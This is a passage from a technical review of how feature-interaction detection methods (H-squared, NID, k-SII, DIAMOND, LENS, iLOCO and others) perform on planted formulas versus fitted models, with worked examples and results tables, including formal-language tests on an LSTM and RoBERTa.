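Some of the missed pairs may not matter to a user. A method that found the 64 pairs above Gao and Sun's 2% threshold and none of the 40 weaker ones would have a mean recall of about 0.72, assuming it was perfect on the two extra functions. NID's mean recall of 0.67 is not far below that. But NID's average precision is lower than its recall, which can only happen if it ranks false pairs above some of the true pairs it found, so missing weak interactions doesn't explain all of its errors.

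A recall of 0.95 also means that the networks had learned many of the faint interactions, which is easier when the data for F1–F10 contain no noise. The two wrong labels in the answer key limit recall to about 0.98. LENS had a recall of only 0.88 on boosted trees. It calculates the score the same way for both models, so this difference most likely comes from what the trees learned.

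## Why can a method succeed on the formula and fail on a model fitted to it?

A method may find an interaction in the formula but miss it in a network trained on data from that formula. The method is at fault only if the network learned the interaction, but the method's score drops even if the network didn't learn it.

### An interaction the network could do without

NID's results on F6 show how a low score can come from the model. Its ranking AUC was 0.98 with an ordinary network but only 0.70 with a network that also had a small separate branch for each feature. The function is:

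F6(x) = exp(|x₁·x₂| + 1) − exp(|x₃ + x₄| + 1) + cos(x₅ + x₆ − x₈) + √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²)

Tsang and colleagues traced the low score to the square-root term, in which x₈, x₉ and x₁₀ all interact. When x₁₀ is 1, this term equals √(1 + x₈² + x₉²), which is close to 1 + ½x₈² + ½x₉² if x₈ and x₉ are small. That approximation is a sum of terms that each contain at most one feature, and the same argument works when x₈ or x₉ is near −1 or 1. Tsang and colleagues plotted what the single-feature branches had learned and found three parabolas, each scaled by about one half, which showed that the network had replaced the three-feature interaction with three main effects.

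The network lost almost no accuracy by missing the interaction. By direct calculation, a sum of three parabolas reproduces about 96% of the variance of the square root, and the part it misses is about 0.03% of the variance of F6. A researcher who looked only at the prediction error would hardly notice that the interaction was missing. Additive Groves, whose scores depend on lost accuracy, also did badly on F6, with an AUC of 0.64.

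NID's score of 0.70 is about what we would expect if it read this network correctly. F6 doesn't contain x₇, and once the branches handle x₉ and x₁₀, the main part of the network makes little use of those two either. These three features appear in 24 of the 45 pairs, including the three true pairs from the square root. If NID ranked the other five true pairs first and these 24 last in random order, its AUC would be 0.73.

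The high score of 0.98 doesn't prove that the ordinary network learned the square root more faithfully. That network has no branches, so it must build even a plain parabola from hidden units that several features can share. NID counts shared units as interactions, even if their joint effects mostly cancel.

On F4, adding the branches raised NID's score from 0.85 to almost 1.00. Tsang and colleagues explain that F2 and F4 contain main effects that an ordinary network can turn into spurious interactions. The two networks have the same mean AUC over all ten functions, but without F6 the mean is 0.94 for the network with branches and 0.92 for the ordinary network.

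### The same methods at both levels

In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Sejong Oh ran the same methods on formulas and on models fitted to them. The formulas have eight features and cover eight scenarios, including an additive one, a single product, two separate products, an exclusive or, a product of three features, and a product that appears only when another feature is high. Oh fitted random forests, boosted trees and neural networks to 3,000 slightly noisy rows from each formula, and repeated everything with five random seeds.

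The table gives precision at k, with k equal to the number of true pairs, averaged over the seven scenarios that contain an interaction. H-squared gives one ranking for the whole dataset, while the other methods rank the pairs separately for each prediction.

| Method | Formula | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII (Shapley interactions) | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
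| Oh's own method | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | n/a | 0.91 | 0.91 | n/a |
| H-squared | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

With eight features, k-SII checked all 256 combinations of present and absent features on both the formulas and the fitted models, so its drop from 1.00 to about 0.94 must come mainly from the models. In the formula, a pair that doesn't interact scores exactly zero, so any true interaction ranks above it, however weak. But fitted models contain small interactions between almost all features. On boosted trees, the highest-scoring pair that doesn't interact in the formula scored about 0.03 standard deviations of the output on average.

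That is enough to change the ranking for some predictions. In Oh's scenario x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃·x₄, 0.03 standard deviations is about 0.036. At x₃ = 0.52 and x₄ = 0.8, the true interaction is only 5 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.03. The true pair ranks first in the formula, but a false pair can easily outrank it in a fitted model.

Oh's method lost more than k-SII on the same models, so the extra loss can't come from the models. Oh attributes it mainly to sampling noise, which can be as large as the weak true interactions when a formula contains several of them. The test on the formula couldn't reveal this weakness because a false pair scores zero there for every sampled row, so sampling noise can't raise it above a true pair.

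The same artifacts affected Oh's labels for how a feature acts, such as "amplified" or "redundant". One rule labels the feature once for each sampled row and takes the most common label. On fitted models, this rule agreed with the label from the exact formula in 42% to 52% of cases, because the small steps in the models made individual rows appear to contain interactions. Averaging the effects first, and ignoring any below a tenth of the output's standard deviation, raised agreement to about 95%. With a cutoff of a hundredth of the standard deviation, agreement was 60% to 70%.

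Sometimes the fitted model differs from the formula by much more than small artifacts. When Oh made x₂ a near-copy of x₁, the fitted models relied mostly on one of the two, and x₂ had no relevant effect in 72% of the predictions from boosted trees. A method that ignores x₂ for those predictions describes the model correctly, even if x₂ matters in the formula.

H-squared's poor results on neural networks come from the method, not from the networks failing to learn the interactions. Its precision is 0.15, not far above the 0.06 or so that a random ranking would get. Averaging k-SII's scores over predictions ranks all the true pairs first on the same networks, so the networks had learned the interactions.

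### Why H-squared fails on fitted models

Gao and Sun write H-squared as

H² = Δ / (M + Δ)

where Δ is the variance of the pair's interaction and M is the variance of its two main effects. The division removes all information about size. A pair with a tiny joint effect gets the highest possible score if that effect is purely an interaction.

Gao and Sun give an example with four independent features, each equal to −1 or 1 with the same probability. The true function is 10x₁ + x₁·x₂, and the fitted model has learned it perfectly except for a small extra term:

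10x₁ + x₁·x₂ + ε·x₃·x₄

For the true pair (x₁, x₂), the main effect 10x₁ has variance 100 and the interaction has variance 1. The spurious pair (x₃, x₄) has no main effects, and its interaction has variance ε².

| Pair | Main effects (M) | Interaction (Δ) | H-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | 100 | 1 | 1/101 |
| (x₃, x₄), ε = 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| (x₃, x₄), ε = 0.001 | 0 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| (x₃, x₄), ε = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |

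Better training makes ε smaller, but the spurious pair keeps its perfect score until ε is exactly zero. The model then equals the formula, and the pair's H-squared is zero divided by zero. If the software treats this as zero, the true pair ranks first. H-squared can therefore rank pairs perfectly on a formula and fail on a model that is almost identical to it.

The same failure could easily occur in Oh's scenarios. For a product of two features drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, H-squared is 1/7, whatever the coefficient. Two irrelevant features rank above that product if more than a seventh of their joint effect in the fitted model is non-additive, even if that effect is negligible.

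Gao and Sun also work out exactly when the division reverses two pairs. Suppose pair u has a stronger interaction than pair v. H-squared still ranks v first if and only if

Mᵤ/Δᵤ > Mᵥ/Δᵥ

This follows from rewriting H-squared as 1/(1 + M/Δ), which depends only on M/Δ, the ratio of main effects to interaction. In the example, the ratio is 100 for the true pair and 0 for the spurious one. In Oh's random forests, H-squared ranked every true pair first, so the false pairs must have had larger main effects, relative to their interactions, than the true pairs had. Oh doesn't investigate why forests differ from boosted trees here.

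The condition also explains the reversals in Gao and Sun's runs on boosted trees. In about 7.5% of the comparisons between a true and a false pair, H-squared ranked the false pair higher while Δ ranked the true pair higher. In these comparisons, the median ratio of main effects to interaction was 736 for the true pair and 103 for the false one, which correspond to H-squared values of about 0.001 and 0.01. Of the false pairs in H-squared's top 15, 88% consisted of two irrelevant features.

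In the F4 run where pairs of irrelevant features took ten of the top 15 places, those pairs had Δ values at least 10,000 times smaller than that of the weakest true pair. Ranking by Δ would have put all ten true pairs first.

The remedy is to rank the pairs by Δ without the division, as LENS does. Gao and Sun, who note that earlier researchers had already dropped the division, prove a guarantee for the resulting ranking. They measure an interaction's strength as the square root of its Δ. If the error in the model's averaged joint effect is within half the strength of the weakest true interaction for every pair, all true pairs rank above all false ones. The guarantee doesn't cover interactions that vanish when the method averages over the other features. H-squared has no comparable guarantee, even for models that approach the formula.

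H-squared still describes a single pair correctly. In Gao and Sun's example, only 1/101 of the joint effect of x₁ and x₂ is non-additive. But H-squared becomes misleading when someone uses it to rank pairs by interaction strength.

### When the model solves the task another way

The models discussed so far have mostly learned a slightly imperfect version of the formula. A model can also reach high accuracy without using the planted structure at all, in which case it is a mistake to compare its explanation with the planted answer.

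In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) planted two relevant objects in each image, one in the center and one at the edge, and trained a network until it classified every training image correctly. Their test showed that the network used only the object at the edge. An explanation that left out the central object would have been faithful to the network, but it would have scored lower against an answer key that listed both objects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that designing the data isn't enough, and they set the weights of their test networks by hand.

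The same problem arises with graph neural networks, which take networks of linked items as input. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes two ways the comparison can go wrong. The model may not rely on the planted explanation, or it may be a weak predictor that uses an entirely different rationale. According to the paper, some existing benchmarks are also too easy, because picking a random node or link can recover the planted explanation. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* is also about evaluating explanations of graph neural networks, and its code includes three benchmarks, called infection, community and saturation.

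Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in a published test. Other researchers had trained a model on images in which dogs and birds had different backgrounds. Because the model could classify the images from the background alone, they concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same dataset and found that it was also accurate on the animals alone. The test's expected explanation was therefore invalid, since the model could use either the animal or the background.

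Zhou and colleagues propose a way to force the model to use the planted feature. Suppose the feature is a watermark on X-ray images that show cancer or no cancer:

1. Keep each image's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. If r is 0.8, a model that uses only the medical content can expect to be right at most 80% of the time.
2. Add the watermark to every image whose new label is "cancer", and to no others. A model that uses the watermark can now be right every time.
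3. Train the model and measure its accuracy on new images. If it is clearly above 80%, the model must be using the watermark.

With r at 0.5, the original content doesn't help predict the new label, so a nearly perfect model must rely almost entirely on the watermark. Zhou and colleagues used this setting to train 100 models on pairs of similar bird species, with changes such as a watermark, blurring or a shift in color. They kept the 70% of models that were more than 95% accurate. No explanation method consistently put nearly all its weight on the altered region. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, did best. Where the altered region covered 40% of the image, SHAP gave it 69% of the total weight on average, compared with 40% for a random explanation. Since the models' accuracy shows that they relied almost entirely on the alteration, the shortfall is an error in the explanations.

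Defining the correct explanation still requires care. If images in one class have a watermark at the top and images in the other have one at the bottom, a model can use only the top and treat a missing watermark there as evidence for the other class. Zhou and colleagues therefore count both places as relevant for every image.

Their experiments concern single features, but a similar argument works for interactions. Suppose two marks each appear independently in half the images, and the label depends only on whether exactly one is present. A model that adds up a separate contribution from each mark can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, so its accuracy is at most 75%. A model that is clearly more accurate must have learned an interaction.

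This objection is weaker for the F1–F10 suite. The features are independent and cover their whole range, so a network that matched the formula everywhere would have the same interactions, whatever its internal structure. The network can differ from the formula only by its prediction error. F6 shows that this error can be enough to lose an interaction, but only a weak one.

### Telling the two errors apart

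Researchers usually check whether a model has learned an interaction by comparing its accuracy on new data with that of the best model that lacks the interaction. In the example with two marks, the model without the interaction gets 75%, so 99% is strong evidence that the fitted model learned it. On F6, a model without the square-root interaction misses only 0.03% of the variance, so even a very small error is weak evidence. Researchers can estimate the difference in accuracy before they test any explanation method by training a second model that can't combine the features in question.

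Researchers can also query the trained model directly. To test the interaction between x₈ and x₉ in F6, they can hold x₁₀ at 0, set x₈ and x₉ to each combination of 0 and 1, and subtract the two mixed outputs from the sum of the other two. The formula gives √2 − 1 − 1 + 0, or about −0.59, while a sum of three parabolas gives zero because it has no interaction. These four predictions from Tsang and colleagues' network would have shown how much of the interaction it had learned at those points.

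If the interaction is present, running several methods on the same model helps locate the fault, as it did for H-squared and k-SII on Oh's networks. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence. If they all miss a pair, the model may not have learned it, but methods that average over the other features can also miss the same interactions.

Testing several kinds of model matters just as much. H-squared scored perfectly on the formulas and on random forests but only 0.15 on a neural network, and a researcher who tested only the first two would have had no reason to expect that low score. Oh makes such failures visible by reporting the results for the formula next to those for each fitted model.

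## How many interactions do methods report that are not there?

A fitted model gives almost every pair of features a nonzero interaction score, so a high rank doesn't prove that two features interact. The list of reported interactions needs a cutoff, and the cutoff is often a convention. Explainable boosting machines, for example, are additive models with some pair terms. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) reports that they rank all pairs with FAST and keep the top ten by default. On data without interactions, this default adds ten false pairs to the model.

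Reporting only the highest-ranked pairs doesn't necessarily avoid false interactions. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) applied H-squared to boosted trees fitted to a standard test function in which only x₁ and x₂ interact. The pairs (x₈, x₉) and (x₇, x₁₀) ranked highest, although none of these four features appears in the formula. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) found many such pairs on the same function. Most of them disappeared when H-squared was left unnormalized, but the user still has to choose a cutoff for what counts as an interaction.

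To base the cutoff on evidence, researchers need to know how high a pair of features can score without interacting. DIAMOND estimates this by adding fake features to the data, while LENS checks each pair against a second model.

### DIAMOND's fake features

Chen and colleagues describe a procedure with five steps:

1. For each feature, generate a knockoff. This is an artificial feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original has, but tells the model nothing about the outcome that the originals don't.
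2. Train one model on the originals and the knockoffs together.
3. Score every pair with an existing method, such as TreeSHAP for tree ensembles.
4. Remove the main effects from the scores.
5. Rank the pairs and choose the longest list whose estimated share of false pairs is within a target. Chen and colleagues use 20%.

Any interaction with a knockoff is false, so these pairs serve as a control. For a given cutoff, the estimated share of false pairs is

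(K − 2·KK) / O

where O is the number of pairs of two originals above the cutoff, K is the number of pairs with at least one knockoff, and KK is the number of pairs with two. If 20 original pairs and six knockoff pairs are above the cutoff, and one of those six has two knockoffs, the estimate is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2.

The subtraction is necessary because there are more knockoff pairs than original pairs. For every false pair of two irrelevant originals, we expect three knockoff pairs to score as high, two of them containing one knockoff and the third containing two knockoffs. K is then 3 and KK is 1, so the formula correctly counts one false pair.

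The estimate only works if knockoff pairs score about as high as false pairs of original features, and without step 4 they score lower. Two important features often get a high pair score even when their effects simply add up, but a knockoff has no effect of its own to raise its pairs' scores. The formula therefore underestimates the number of false pairs. Chen and colleagues correct this with a regression that predicts each pair's score from the individual importance of its two features. They keep only the part of the score that the regression doesn't predict.

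On F1–F10, the average share of false pairs stayed below 20% for every kind of model they tried, but it exceeded the target when they skipped step 4. Chen, Noble and Lu (2023) had found the same problem in an earlier version of the method, *DeepROCK*, and used a simpler correction. They divided each pair's score by the geometric mean of its features' individual scores. Without this correction, power was nearly perfect but false discoveries were not controlled. The correction hardly changed the ranking AUC, except on F7, so a researcher who measured only the AUC would have missed the problem.

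Chen and colleagues also tried knockoffs that were meant to be bad, made by shuffling each feature's values across rows, and the error still stayed below the target. But the features in F1–F10 are independent, and a shuffled copy of an independent feature is still a valid knockoff, so this result is weak evidence that DIAMOND tolerates bad knockoffs when features are correlated.

The printed rule can underestimate the error when the list is short. If a pair of originals ranks first, K is zero at that point, so the estimated error is zero and DIAMOND reports at least that pair. Even with perfect knockoffs and no interactions in the data, this would happen in about a quarter of runs, which puts the true error rate above 20%. The usual knockoff rule for single features avoids this by adding 1 to the count of knockoffs.

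### LENS's second model

Gao and Sun instead use the fact that two models trained on separate data make different random errors. LENS works as follows:

1. Split the rows into three equal parts. Train one model on the first part and another of the same kind on the second.
2. For each pair, set the two features to a grid of values and average the first model's predictions over real rows. Subtract the row and column means, which leaves a table of the pair's interaction pattern.
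3. Make the same table for the second model, taking the real rows from the third part of the data.
4. Calculate how much of the first model's pattern the second model reproduces.
5. Keep the pair if the reproduced strength is significantly above a minimum, after correcting for the number of pairs tested.

In step 4, LENS multiplies the two tables cell by cell, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the first table's squared entries. Suppose the first table has the rows (6.7, −6.7), (6.7, −6.7) and (−13.3, 13.3). If every entry in the second table is half as large, the result is 0.5. If the second table has the rows (10, −10), (−10, 10) and (0, 0), the products cancel and the result is 0. In that case, the second model's interaction is similar in strength to the first's but has an unrelated pattern.

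The minimum in step 5 is the largest of three numbers: a quarter of the pair's strength in the first model, a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions. The last of these, the size floor, is there because two models of the same kind can also make the same systematic errors. Gao and Sun give the example of a small tree that learns a·x₁ + b·x₂, where both features are either −1 or 1. If the tree splits on x₂ only when x₁ is 1, it computes

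a·x₁ + (b/2)·x₂ + (b/2)·x₁·x₂

The product is spurious, but the same kind of tree will produce it on every sample.

On null designs, these shared errors can produce a long list of false pairs. Without the size floor, LENS with neural networks returned an average of 403 pairs from 50 features that had no interactions. A typical false pair reproduced about 0.16% of the spread of the predictions, compared with 24% for a typical true pair in the design with three interactions.

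The second model matters just as much. When Gao and Sun used only the first model and the size floor, they got about three false pairs in every null run with boosted trees. Requiring a pair to be strong in both models, without comparing the patterns, hardly helped. The significance test had almost no effect. Changing its level from 1% to 20% left every list on synthetic data unchanged, because thousands of rows make the sampling error tiny.

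### Lists with three true pairs and with none

Gao and Sun compared LENS with DIAMOND, FAST and two other approaches. *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework* (2023) explains that FAST fits a simple interaction model to what the main effects leave unexplained. It ranks the pairs by how much this reduces the error. Gao and Sun used validation error to choose how many of the ranked pairs to keep, up to a maximum of 20.

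For H-squared, they fitted an additive model, simulated new outcomes from it, and refitted the trees 100 times to see how high the scores get without interactions. With 100 refits, a p-value based on ranks can't be smaller than 1/101. Keeping three of 1,225 pairs requires a p-value of about 1/63,000, which would take roughly five days of refitting, so they approximated the distribution of scores with a normal curve. LENS takes two fits and about four minutes.

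The third approach was iLOCO, from Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*. It retrains the model without each feature and without both, and calculates

Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

where each Δ is the resulting increase in prediction error. If two independent features contribute additively, removing both costs as much as the two separate removals combined, so the score is zero. For a product of two features with mean zero, removing either one already loses the whole product, so the score is positive. The Split version retrains the model for every pair. The minipatch version trains thousands of small models on random subsets of rows and features, then compares those that happen to lack the features in question.

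The table shows the results with 50 features, averaged over 20 datasets of 20,000 rows each. The sparse design has three interacting pairs out of 1,225, and the null design has only main effects.

| Method | Sparse: pairs reported | Sparse: share false | Sparse: power | Null: runs with any pair | Null: pairs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, boosted trees | 3.0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 10% | 0.1 |
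| LENS, neural network | 3.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.0 |
| DIAMOND, boosted trees | 4.0 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 90% | 2.6 |
| DIAMOND, neural network | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 65% | 1.8 |
| FAST | 20.0 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 30% | 1.6 |
| H-squared with refits | 73.5 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 100% | 25.1 |
| iLOCO-Split | 399.1 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 45% | 9.3 |
| iLOCO, minipatches | 487.6 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 609.5 |

DIAMOND kept its error below 20% on the sparse design but not on the null design. But its lists of false pairs were short, and a user is much better off with two or three false leads than with 600. In 96% of DIAMOND's false pairs with boosted trees, both features had main effects. Gao and Sun explain that the trees spread a little of these curved main effects over the pair, whereas knockoffs have no effect to spread. Step 4 evidently doesn't remove all of this difference.

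With a stricter target of 5%, DIAMOND returned pairs on the null design just as often. This is expected from its formula. For a list of up to four pairs, the estimated error is either at most zero or at least 25%, so the same short lists pass under both targets.

LENS had an advantage here because Gao and Sun chose its size floor partly to keep it from returning pairs in null runs. They picked the smallest value that gave a false pair in fewer than one null run in ten and recovered the sparse design in at least 95% of runs. They used separate pilot datasets, but the designs appear to be the same. With a floor of 1% instead of 2%, LENS with boosted trees returned a pair in 25% of the null runs with 50 features, still far below DIAMOND's 90%.

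iLOCO had looked much better in its developers' tests. Little and colleagues used ten features and 500 rows, and counted how often the pair (x₁, x₂) got the highest score. This measures ranking, so it doesn't show how many false pairs the method would report. One of their scenarios treats (x₁, x₂) as non-interacting although the formula contains x₁·x₂·x₃, which would make it a true pair in F1–F10. The minipatch version almost never ranked it first, and they count this as a success. But each small model saw only two of the ten features, so none could have learned a product of three.

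They also checked the minipatch version's confidence intervals, which contained their target slightly more often than the intended 90%. But the target is the score the procedure would give with unlimited small models, and Gao and Sun point out that this score isn't zero for an additive function. With ten features and two per model, a given feature appears in 20% of all the models, 22% of those that lack one other feature, and 25% of those that lack two. Removing a feature therefore also strengthens the effects of the others, and the score includes the difference. Gao and Sun got lists just as long with 100,000 small models.

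### How much depends on the size floor?

On F1–F10, LENS with boosted trees found 91% of the material pairs and reported no false ones. DIAMOND with boosted trees found 45%, and on average 7% of the pairs it reported were false. FAST and H-squared found every material pair, but at least half of the pairs they reported were false.

"Material" here means above Gao and Sun's 2% cutoff, which is also LENS's own minimum size. Of the pairs above 1%, LENS found 76% with boosted trees and 81% with networks, against 38% for DIAMOND. Over all 104 labelled pairs, average power with boosted trees was 0.62 for LENS and 0.31 for DIAMOND. LENS appears to find nearly every interacting pair when the 2% cutoff is applied, but it also leads DIAMOND without the cutoff.

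Changing the floor inside LENS has a larger effect. The next table shows results for boosted trees when only the floor changes and the definition of a material pair stays at 2%. The last column combines null designs with and without correlated features, and with 10, 30 and 50 features.

| Size floor | Material pairs found in F1–F10 | Share false in F1–F10 | Null runs with any pair |
|---|---|---|---|
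| None | 100% | 0.24 | 93% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.06 | 49% |
| 1% | 100% | 0.00 | 33% |
| 2% | 91% | 0.00 | 6% |
| 3% | 82% | 0.00 | 0% |
| 5% | 64% | 0.00 | 0% |

A researcher who tested only on F1–F10 would choose 1%, which finds every material pair there without error. That setting gives a false pair in a third of the null runs. F1–F10 can't reveal this problem because every function in the suite has interactions.

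### When one feature copies another

Suppose a formula contains x₁·x₂, and x₃ is a noisy copy of x₁ that doesn't appear in the formula. If the features are normally distributed with mean zero and the copy has a correlation of 0.9 with the original, x₃·x₂ accounts for 81% of the variance of x₁·x₂. A model might therefore learn

0.875·x₁·x₂ + 0.125·x₃·x₂

This misses only about 0.3% of the interaction's variance, so the error would barely affect the model's accuracy. The model has an interaction between x₂ and x₃ even though the formula does not.

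In Gao and Sun's design with one true pair and noisy copies of its features, the results with 50 features were:

| Method | Pairs reported | Share false | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, boosted trees | 3.0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| LENS, neural network | 1.1 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, boosted trees | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DIAMOND, neural network | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| FAST | 8.9 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| H-squared with refits | 87.4 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
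| iLOCO-Split | 181.6 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| iLOCO, minipatches | 588.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With boosted trees, LENS returned the true pair and two pairs involving copies in 19 of 20 runs. The two extra pairs are not in the formula, but both models had learned them at about a seventh of the true pair's strength, so the list describes the trees correctly. Networks relied much less on the copies, and LENS returned the true pair alone in 56 of 60 runs with 10, 30 or 50 features. The networks still contained some of these interactions, and with 50 features, a floor of 1% raised the share of false pairs from 0.03 to 0.36.

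DIAMOND's error of 0.12 with networks is less impressive than it looks, because it missed the true pair in 80% of runs and often reported nothing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that DIAMOND also can't tell direct interactions from "transitive" ones, where two features each interact with a third. They consider both kinds non-additive. But in x₁·x₂ + x₂·x₃, x₁ and x₃ do not interact under the definition they use, so reporting that pair would be an error.

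Raising the size floor to 10% leaves LENS with boosted trees reporting almost no pairs involving copies, but it also loses 84% of the material pairs in F1–F10. Gao and Sun suggest training the second model with a different algorithm, such as a network to check the trees. This would probably remove the copies, along with any true interaction that only one kind of model can learn. They haven't tested it, and the resulting list would describe what two kinds of model agree on instead of what one model computes.

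Correlation also affects methods that set features to every combination of values, as LENS and H-squared do. In an experiment in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023), x₁ was nearly a copy of x₃, so the training data never paired a low value of one with a high value of the other. The network still explained 92% of the variance in new data, compared with 94% when the features were independent. But averaging over all combinations includes predictions for inputs unlike any in the training data, and training does not keep the network close to the formula on those inputs. Two models of the same kind may behave alike there, so LENS can confirm an interaction that would not appear with any real input. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* reports a moderate interaction between two correlated features in a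 random forest, although the formula only adds their effects.

*SAILS* reduces this problem by measuring effects near real data points. In its tests, it correctly found no interaction between a feature and a noise feature strongly correlated with it. That is easier than the case in Gao and Sun's design, where the copy of a feature seems to interact with the feature that the original interacts with.

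Correlation between two important features can make the iLOCO score negative. If x₁ and x₂ are near-copies, removing either one increases prediction error only slightly because the other replaces it, but removing both increases it a lot. Little and colleagues treat a strongly negative score as a useful sign that two features are both important and correlated. But correlated features may also interact, and the negative part of the score can then cancel the positive part and hide the interaction.

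## Can interactions be planted in language and image tasks?

Researchers can plant interactions in text and images, but words and pixels depend on their neighbors, which makes the tests harder to build. In most of the F1–F10 suite, a method can replace one feature's value with another and still have a normal input. If it deletes a bracket from a string or a word from a sentence, the result may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the model's output hard to interpret. The method therefore needs a plausible replacement for what it removes. Researchers also need evidence that the model learned the planted rule, because text and images often contain other clues to the right answer.

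### Formal languages

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, used artificial languages whose grammar they knew. They generated valid strings, corrupted copies of them with a minimal change, and trained a small network to tell the two apart. The network was an LSTM, which reads one symbol at a time, with a single layer of 20 hidden units. It classified every training and test string correctly. They used three languages:

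- **Identity rule:** the first two symbols are the same and the rest are random. A corrupted string changes one of the first two, as in *aabcb* to *cabcb*. Only the first two symbols interact.
- **Brackets:** round and square brackets are correctly nested, as in ([]). A corrupted string has one bracket changed to any other. The key pairs each opening bracket with its partner.
- **Palindromes:** the second half mirrors the first but uses separate symbols, as in *abBA*. The key pairs each symbol with its mirror image.

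Each method's score is its average relative rank, which measures how highly the method ranks each symbol's correct partner among all the other symbols, from 0 for last place to 1 for first. Random rankings give about 0.5. The measure is lenient, like the ranking AUC, because ranking the partner second in a string of 20 symbols still gives about 0.95.

### Does perfect accuracy prove that the network learned the rule?

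It proves that the first two symbols interact under the identity rule. Suppose the network's score were a sum g(first) + h(second), with valid strings scoring above some threshold and invalid strings below it. Strings starting with *aa* and *bb* are valid, so g(a) + h(a) + g(b) + h(b) is more than twice the threshold. Strings starting with *ab* and *ba* are invalid, so the same sum is less than twice the threshold, which is impossible.

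A network could classify every string in Jumelet and Zuidema's bracket task correctly by counting brackets, without matching any bracket to its partner. Every valid string has as many opening as closing brackets of each type, and changing one bracket always upsets this balance. The possibility of counting contradicts their argument that a network can reach perfect accuracy only by relying on the grammar.

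Three methods ranked the matching bracket first essentially every time, which suggests that the network did more than count. A network that only counts treats all closing round brackets alike, so no method could consistently pick out the matching one. These rankings are good evidence, but they come from the explanations that the experiment was meant to test.

The bracket key also leaves out some interactions. Let the output be 1 for a valid string and 0 for an invalid one, and replace brackets in `([])` with the other type. Replacing both outer brackets gives `[[]]`, which is valid, so the four-corner difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Replacing the first two brackets gives `[(])`, which is invalid, so the difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Brackets that aren't partners therefore interact too, but less strongly. Ranking handles this well because partners should still rank higher, but a method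 that listed all interacting pairs would be penalized for correct answers.

### Which settings recovered the rules?

The choice of replacement mattered as much as the choice of method. For the identity rule, the average relative ranks were:

| Method | Symbols from valid strings | Symbols from corrupted strings | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Ablation | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Archipelago | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
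| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

Group Ablation replaces two symbols and measures how much the output changes. If the replacements come from a valid string, the new first two symbols still match, so this pair stands out. If they come from a corrupted string, the new symbols don't match. Archipelago's scoring step keeps a group of symbols and replaces everything else. Keeping two matching symbols repairs a corrupted string but makes no difference to a string that was already valid.

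However, Group Ablation doesn't isolate interactions. For x₁ + x₂, it returns the sum of two main effects. It can succeed on the identity rule because neither of the first two symbols predicts the label by itself. On a function with strong main effects, it would give high scores to pairs of important features even if they didn't interact.

The other two languages have several true pairs per string. Each cell below gives the result for brackets, then for palindromes:

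| Method | Zeros | Fixed swap | Samples from valid strings | Joint sample | Conditional sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Ablation | 0.68 / 0.45 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.94 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.58 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.88 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
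| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 / 0.51 | 0.84 / 0.64 | 0.72 / 0.69 | n/a | n/a |
| Archipelago | 0.47 / 0.36 | 0.53 / 0.45 | 0.25 / 0.44 | n/a | n/a |

The fixed swap changes each bracket to the other type, or each palindrome symbol to another in a way that keeps the palindrome valid. It works well because it respects the grammar, but English has no obvious equivalent. The joint sample draws all the missing symbols together from the training strings, while the conditional sample draws them only from strings that match the remaining symbols. Jumelet and Zuidema could do this because their languages are small enough to list every string up to a certain length. For English, they suggest using a second language model to propose the missing words.

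Zeros are a common default replacement, but they did badly with every method. Archipelago never scored above 0.55 on brackets with any replacement. The plain second derivative, which needs no replacement, scored 0.93 on the identity rule but only 0.41 on brackets and 0.52 on palindromes.

### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then tested a version of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, that was trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. This task had no planted rule, so they compared the interaction scores with each sentence's dependency tree, a diagram of its grammar that links every word except the root to one parent word. They used only sentences of at most 14 tokens so they could calculate the Shapley indices exactly.

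| Method | Zeros | Padding token | Words drawn separately | Words drawn jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Ablation | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
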